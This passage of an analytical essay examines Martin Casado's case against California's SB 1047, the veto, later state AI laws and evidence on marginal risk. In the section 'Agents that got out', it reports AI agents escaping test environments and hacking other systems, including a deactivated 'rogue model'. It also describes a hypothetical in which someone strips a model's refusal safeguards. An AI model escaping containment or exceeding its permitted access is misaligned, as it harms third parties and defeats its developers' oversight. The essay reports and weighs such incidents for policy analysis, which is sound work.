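Neither part was accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold, and Calvin said the best estimates he had seen put its cost far below $100 million. In the EU, Meta was withholding only its multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the company's problem was with how GDPR, the EU's privacy law, applied to training on Europeans' data, not with the EU's AI Act. Meta still planned to release a larger text-only Llama in the EU. It also planned to launch the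 multimodal model in Britain, where privacy law is nearly identical, because British regulators were clearer about what they wanted.

The episode does support the narrower claim that legal uncertainty can keep an open model out of a market. Developers of open models also had a particular reason to worry about SB 1047, because it would have required them to take reasonable care against harm from modified versions of their models, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. Wiener addressed part of this concern by exempting copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement.

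Calvin accepted that the rest was a real disagreement. He imagined Meta testing a future model, "Llama 7", and finding that it can easily break into critical infrastructure. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and releases the weights. Someone removes the safeguard for a small sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought that Meta should not be able to disclaim all responsibility, because it could have foreseen what would happen. For a model like that, Casado was right that the bill would discourage release, and its supporters wanted it to. Casado did not tell Krishnan whether he thought Meta should release such a model. He argued that such models did not exist and that startups and academics depended on existing ones.

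### Whether size matters, and who is liable

Casado's most sweeping claim was that there "isn't a shred of evidence" connecting a model's safety with the computation used to train it. He said someone could spend $1 million training a small model on classified data and get something very dangerous, or spend $100 million and get something harmless. He repeated his claim that language models only average their training text, and argued that large general models might even be safer because they could not invent a new nerve agent, whereas a small model built for chemistry might.

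His example shows that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. Calvin agreed that this was "definitely true" and called the objection fair. But training compute is still relevant to risk. Ability rises with it so regularly that Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores to within a factor of about two on average. A more capable general model can help with more tasks, including harmful ones, unless something prevents it.

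Calvin defended the threshold as a practical compromise, like a speed limit. Drivers would be safer with a limit that changed with the traffic, but nobody would know what it was. He also doubted that a state law could do much about a dangerous model that costs $10,000 to train, since too many people could make one. This is a sensible reason to start with expensive models, but it means the bill would have done little about the small, specialized models that worried Casado.

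On liability, Casado said the bill "throws out 20 years of discussion" about how to regulate software. Wiener replied that ordinary tort law already lets people sue a developer whose model harms them, and that the bill was narrower because only the attorney general could sue under it. Calvin added that no common-law rule exempts a company from liability because a computer caused the harm. An open-source license can limit what users may claim from a developer, but it doesn't bind third parties who are harmed.

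The firm pointed out in its letter that courts often reject negligence claims over software when a contract governs its use. But the rule it cited concerns purely financial losses, and SB 1047 was mainly about deaths and physical destruction. Casado's case was stronger on the duties that applied before any harm occurred, because American law had rarely, if ever, required software developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and prepare for a shutdown before releasing a general-purpose product.

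Wiener also understated what his bill did. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. By Calvin's own summary, the bill at that point allowed penalties for violations that harmed nobody. The August amendments removed those penalties, but even the final text did not require a catastrophe before the attorney general could sue.

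Wiener also gave assurances that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it covered anyone doing business there. The firm replied that the text contained no such condition, and that courts would presume the bill applied only within the state. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention California. A court would probably have had to decide whether the law applied outside the state.

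### The veto

Newsom (2024) accepted much of Casado's case. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system involved sensitive data or critical decisions, and he wanted rules based on evidence. Casado had told Krishnan that if the state had to act before research caught up, it should regulate applications such as deepfakes and sexual images of children. Newsom noted that he had just signed over a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

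But Newsom rejected the view that the state should wait. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and California could not hold off until after a major catastrophe. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His complaint that the bill left out smaller models could even be a reason to regulate more of them. Casado wanted to establish that AI created new risks before regulating it, and thought existing software law was enough in the meantime.

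Wiener said the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. In a December essay, *a16z partner Martin Casado*, Casado (2024) wrote that advocates of common-sense regulation had "breathed a sigh of relief".

### The laws that followed

Newsom asked a group of experts to help design a replacement. Fei-Fei Li, whom Casado had cited as one of the most credible opponents of SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Their report on frontier AI policy, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those practices, and that the law protect whistleblowers. The group considered training computation a useful trigger for regulation but advised combining it with other measures.

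Wiener turned many of these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It keeps the 10^26 threshold that Casado had ridiculed, but its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every startup. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require audits or make developers withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk.

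Other states went further in some respects. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same revenue floor, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. After Casado and his allies defeated SB 1047, three states thus passed milder laws. The next dispute was over whether Congress should override such laws.

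California has not visibly lost its lead in AI. In 2024, Newsom said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all based in the state, still led the rankings in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect. The firm had warned that SB 1047 would add to an exodus from the state, but its examples, including Tesla's move to Texas, dated from 2020 and 2021, before California had any law on frontier AI.

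American companies also kept releasing open models. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August. Meta postponed its largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, although no law like SB 1047 was in force. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10^25 operations, so the vetoed bill probably would not have covered it. The argument over open weights continued into the summer of 2026, when Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed a statement defending them. Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban".

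This is only weak evidence against Casado's warnings. He was predicting the effects of SB 1047, which never became law, and SB 53 lacks the provisions he considered most harmful. A huge investment boom could also hide moderate damage, since California might have grown faster without SB 53. The Illinois audits will be a better test of what compliance costs, but they will apply to companies far larger than the startups he said he was defending.

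## The marginal-risk test from late 2024, and the evidence since

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, hundreds of other AI bills were still moving through state legislatures. Casado wanted a general rule for judging them, and in a December 2024 essay for Fortune he proposed that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk. The term usually means the risk a technology adds beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines.

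Casado reasoned that AI is software, which decades of law already cover, so new rules are worth having only if AI brings a new kind of danger that those laws can't handle. He argued that nobody had shown that it did, so governments should study the question first and legislate once they knew what they were trying to prevent. He thought a rule written earlier might miss the real danger or even make it worse, and would slow useful work either way. Most of this argument depends on his claim that nobody had shown a new danger, which could be true in 2024 but no longer hold two years later.

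Casado used the internet as a precedent. As a researcher at Stanford, he had helped create and teach a course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, President Clinton's former defense secretary. He told Aarthi and Sriram that the internet had met the test for marginal risk because it made countries that relied on it more vulnerable than enemies that didn't, and because real attacks had occurred. He cited the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers.

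The worm is a less clear precedent than he suggested. Prosecutors convicted its author under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed two years before the attack. The main new measure was a government-funded center at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of attacks and coordinated the response. The case therefore supports both Casado's trust in existing law and incident reporting, which SB 53 now requires of large AI developers. The country could also learn from the worm without lasting harm, because most of the machines were running again within days.

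Casado would regulate what people do with AI. He suggested looking at deepfakes, sexual images of children, and whether models reveal personal data. Congress took this approach in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. He also accepts rules that depend on where a computer operates, such as in an airplane, and wrote in Fortune that export restrictions on chips had probably done the United States some good. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Casado's firm, a16z, used the firm's slogan for this position as the title of *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025).

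### Two meanings of marginal risk

The idea came from academics. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess the danger of open-weight models. An analyst names a threat, asks how serious it already is and how good the existing defenses are, and then estimates how much risk open models add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. The paper found too little research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse to determine how much risk open models added. This supported Casado's view that the evidence was missing.

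Kapoor and Bommasani were measuring an increase in risk, but Casado defined marginal risk in Fortune as "a new class of risk" that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", which is a much harder standard to meet. Suppose AI let ten times as many criminals break into hospital networks using methods that experts already knew. That would be a large marginal risk under Kapoor and Bommasani's method. It might not count under Casado's definition, because breaking into hospital networks is not a new kind of crime.

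He also relied heavily on Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who had called marginal risk an open research question. Song, Fei-Fei Li and others wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. According to Brice, it called for a better understanding of the risks, more transparency about how companies design and develop models, better monitoring of harms after release, and methods for managing those risks. Casado mostly cited the call for research. The call for transparency fits his position less well because it concerns how companies build models. Li also founded World Labs, in which Casado invested, so she was not an entirely independent authority for him, although her views on AI policy are her own.

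### Whether to wait for proof

The main objection is that waiting for proof can mean acting too late. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared calls for more evidence on AI to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also pointed out that the companies building AI hold much of the evidence about it. A government that requires proof before acting but lets those companies keep the evidence private may never get that proof. They therefore wanted early rules to produce evidence, for example through reporting duties and access for outside researchers.

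Casado gave his fullest reply in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), a podcast with Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer. He said existing policy was an equilibrium between innovation and safety, and between what good and bad people can do with technology. He argued that changing it might slow medical research or weaken the country's defenses, so any change needed a better justification than "maybe it's dangerous". He added that this kind of precaution had not worked for innovation in modern times.

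Casado is right that delay has drawbacks, and this is a good argument against banning a technology or requiring companies to get a license for it. The argument is much weaker against requiring them to report accidents or publish test results, because that is a small burden and would supply the evidence he wants.

Perault also asked about people who think governments waited too long to regulate social media. Casado answered that social media was a use of the internet, and that nobody sensible would have stopped internet research because of it. His answer addressed what to regulate, though Perault had asked when. He did acknowledge that governments might not have been "aggressive enough" about social media, which implies that waiting can be a mistake even when the rules concern uses.

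### His two false alarms

One of Casado's two examples in Fortune of fears that had come to nothing was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that he said "many decried" as too dangerous to release. Its developer, OpenAI, had itself held back the full version, worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers thought this was an overreaction. OpenAI released smaller versions first, reported no strong evidence of misuse, and then published the full model. GPT-2 was a false alarm, as Casado wrote, but the caution only delayed the full release by nine months. OpenAI waited, looked for evidence and changed its mind, which is roughly how Casado thinks policy should work.

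His other example was the fear that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election. He wrote that there had not been "a single meaningful example" of this, and the evidence supports him. The best-known case was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and told Democrats not to vote. There is no sign that it affected the result, and regulators fined the consultant behind it $6 million under existing laws. Kapoor and Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that about half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

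But two failed predictions don't show that the next one will fail, and neither concerned the dangers that most worried Casado's opponents. He also wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing driverless cars and medical diagnosis. Those examples are good evidence that AI is useful, but they provide little evidence about what criminals might do with it.

### Cyberattacks and biology

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with a small team stepping in at a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases, and Claude sometimes gave them passwords that didn't work. This was an old kind of crime, carried out mostly with ordinary hacking tools.

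Five months later, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, to give defenders time to strengthen their systems (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Anthropic called the model "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation" in documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. With little human guidance, Mythos could find software flaws that the developers didn't know about and, in many cases, write a working attack.

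*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reasonably questioned this evidence because Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate for Mythos's unfiltered output. Security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but if the unfiltered output included thousands of false alarms, skilled people would still have to separate them from the real flaws.

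Later figures show the effect beyond a few chosen examples. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Since the total has doubled, a steady share means that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

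An AI model that can find unknown software flaws and write its own attacks clearly poses a marginal risk by Kapoor and Bommasani's standard. Whether it does by Casado's is arguable, because finding and exploiting flaws is a very old kind of attack, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. But Casado counted the Morris worm as a new kind of threat because it did something earlier attacks had not, and by that reasoning such a model qualifies at least as well. Anne Neuberger, an adviser to his firm and formerly the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, has gone further than Casado. She said on a16z's policy podcast that the threat landscape had "fundamentally changed", though she thought defense might change for the better as well.

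The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. In January 2024 the research organization RAND reported an exercise in which teams with a language model produced attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet, which supported Casado's position. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help someone without expert training. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't demonstrate a danger, so Casado can still say that nobody has publicly produced the evidence of new biological risk he asked for.

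The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews such evidence for governments. Its second edition, from February 2026, described criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It also judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of human control but were improving at the relevant skills.

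### Agents that got out

In the January 2026 podcast, Casado said it might be time to discuss new rules on development if someone could "develop something that, you know, you couldn't contain" and show that this was a risk today's computer systems don't have. "We have not shown that at all," he said.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. One case involved Hugging Face. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress to preview a new model, he told reporters that the hack had not really come up and that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the "rogue model".

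This was a failure of containment, so "not at all" is no longer accurate. OpenAI could still switch the model off, unlike the uncontainable system Casado had imagined. The incident is also the hardest case for his distinction between use and development. When a test goes wrong, the developer is the only user, and the harm happens while the company is still building or evaluating the model. A law on misuse also works badly when nobody intended the break-in. Casado could answer, correctly, that a victim can sue the developer for negligence, but a lawsuit comes after the damage.

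This is the best evidence so far of a new class of risk. The cyberattacks that people directed are mostly an old risk at a much larger scale, although Casado's definition leaves it unclear when an increase in an old risk is serious enough to count.

### What he said after the veto

Casado told a Fortune conference in December 2024 that, as a venture capitalist, he was clearly biased. "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation," he said, according to Brice. He hoped academics and technologists would lead it instead. He conceded that making AI developers liable might be worthwhile, but said it would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

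In The Generalist's *Why a16z's Martin Casado believes the AI boom still has years* (2025), Casado said he got involved because he thought nobody was defending AI in policy debates. He also said he would never go into politics, where "everybody just lies to each other all the time".

But Casado kept arguing in public. In *The State of American AI Policy* (August 2025), Casado, Midha and Torenberg celebrated Washington's move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and credited President Trump's AI Action Plan with putting scientific progress and open source at the center of policy. But Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later reported that a new frontier model had made officials reconsider AI safety, a year after they had "all but sneered" at it.

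By January 2026 his tone was milder in some ways. He said of building AI systems, "Maybe you do want to regulate, maybe you do", but added that lawmakers first had to know what was different about them. He still said the marginal risk was unknown and still cited Song. He also complained that academics and other venture capitalists had left one side of the debate almost unrepresented.

### The 80% figure

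By then, his other main subject was China. He said in the January podcast that when a startup pitching to a16z uses an open model, "I would say 80% of the time" the model is Chinese. The figure is an estimate from one investor's meetings, and it leaves out startups that use only closed models. If, for example, a quarter of the startups he met used open models, 20% of them all would be using Chinese ones. The firm's paper on open-source leadership gives 80% for developers who build with open-source tools, a much broader group than the founders who pitch to a16z.

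Usage data suggests a lower share. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, published a study with a16z. Chinese open models had accounted for about 13% of usage over the previous year, roughly the same as open models from all other countries combined. Their use was growing quickly, and the data covers usage worldwide rather than the choices of American startups. It therefore doesn't refute Casado, but it does show that 80% doesn't describe the whole market well.

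Casado blamed the gap mostly on uncertainty about future regulation and on copyright lawsuits, which he thought deterred American companies from releasing strong open models. He admitted that regulation was not the whole explanation. He also said that the leader in a technology usually keeps its product closed, while the company in second place opens its own to win users. This explains the Chinese strategy even without American regulation.

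He worried that a Chinese developer could withhold its largest model for six months, which would put American startups permanently behind. This danger is plausible, though it comes with depending on any supplier. His commercial interest is mixed. Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, reported that the sale of OpenRouter, which earns money from both Chinese and American models, returned more than 50 times the investment in two years.

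### The firm's politics

a16z's political campaign is much larger than Casado's. In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to startups, and that month they announced their support for Trump. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, wrote that the firm was spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy and had helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Johnston's organization, The Midas Project, campaigns against the conduct of AI companies, so his is a critic's account. He also noted that former partners had taken senior government jobs. One was Krishnan, who had interviewed Casado about SB 1047 and became a White House adviser on AI.

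The firm's main aim was federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which Johnston says the firm had successfully pushed for. The order asked two White House advisers to recommend legislation. In a discussion published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), one speaker described their proposal as three sparse pages that combined "very broad preemption" with very little federal policy, and pointed out that it would have no effect unless Congress passed it.

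Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, expects debate over a federal minimum that states could exceed, nearly the opposite of what the firm wanted. Casado himself complained about uncertainty. He said another investor had just withdrawn an offer to a startup because of it, probably killing the company. He didn't name the startup, so nobody can check the story, but two years of argument over whether state laws will survive can't have made such decisions easier.

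Casado's side gained powerful allies on open models in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to matching the best American models, and companies feared that Washington would respond with restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of a letter opposing such restrictions. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organized the letter and 235 companies signed it. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find flaws in open ones. Casado had made much the same case to the Senate in 2023. He had also warned then that large incumbents would use regulation to shut out open competitors, but by July 2026 most of the largest were defending open models.

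Four days after the date on that letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Casado had said in January that many experts agreed with him about waiting for evidence of marginal risk, but by July many of the people building the most capable systems wanted governments to start preparing.
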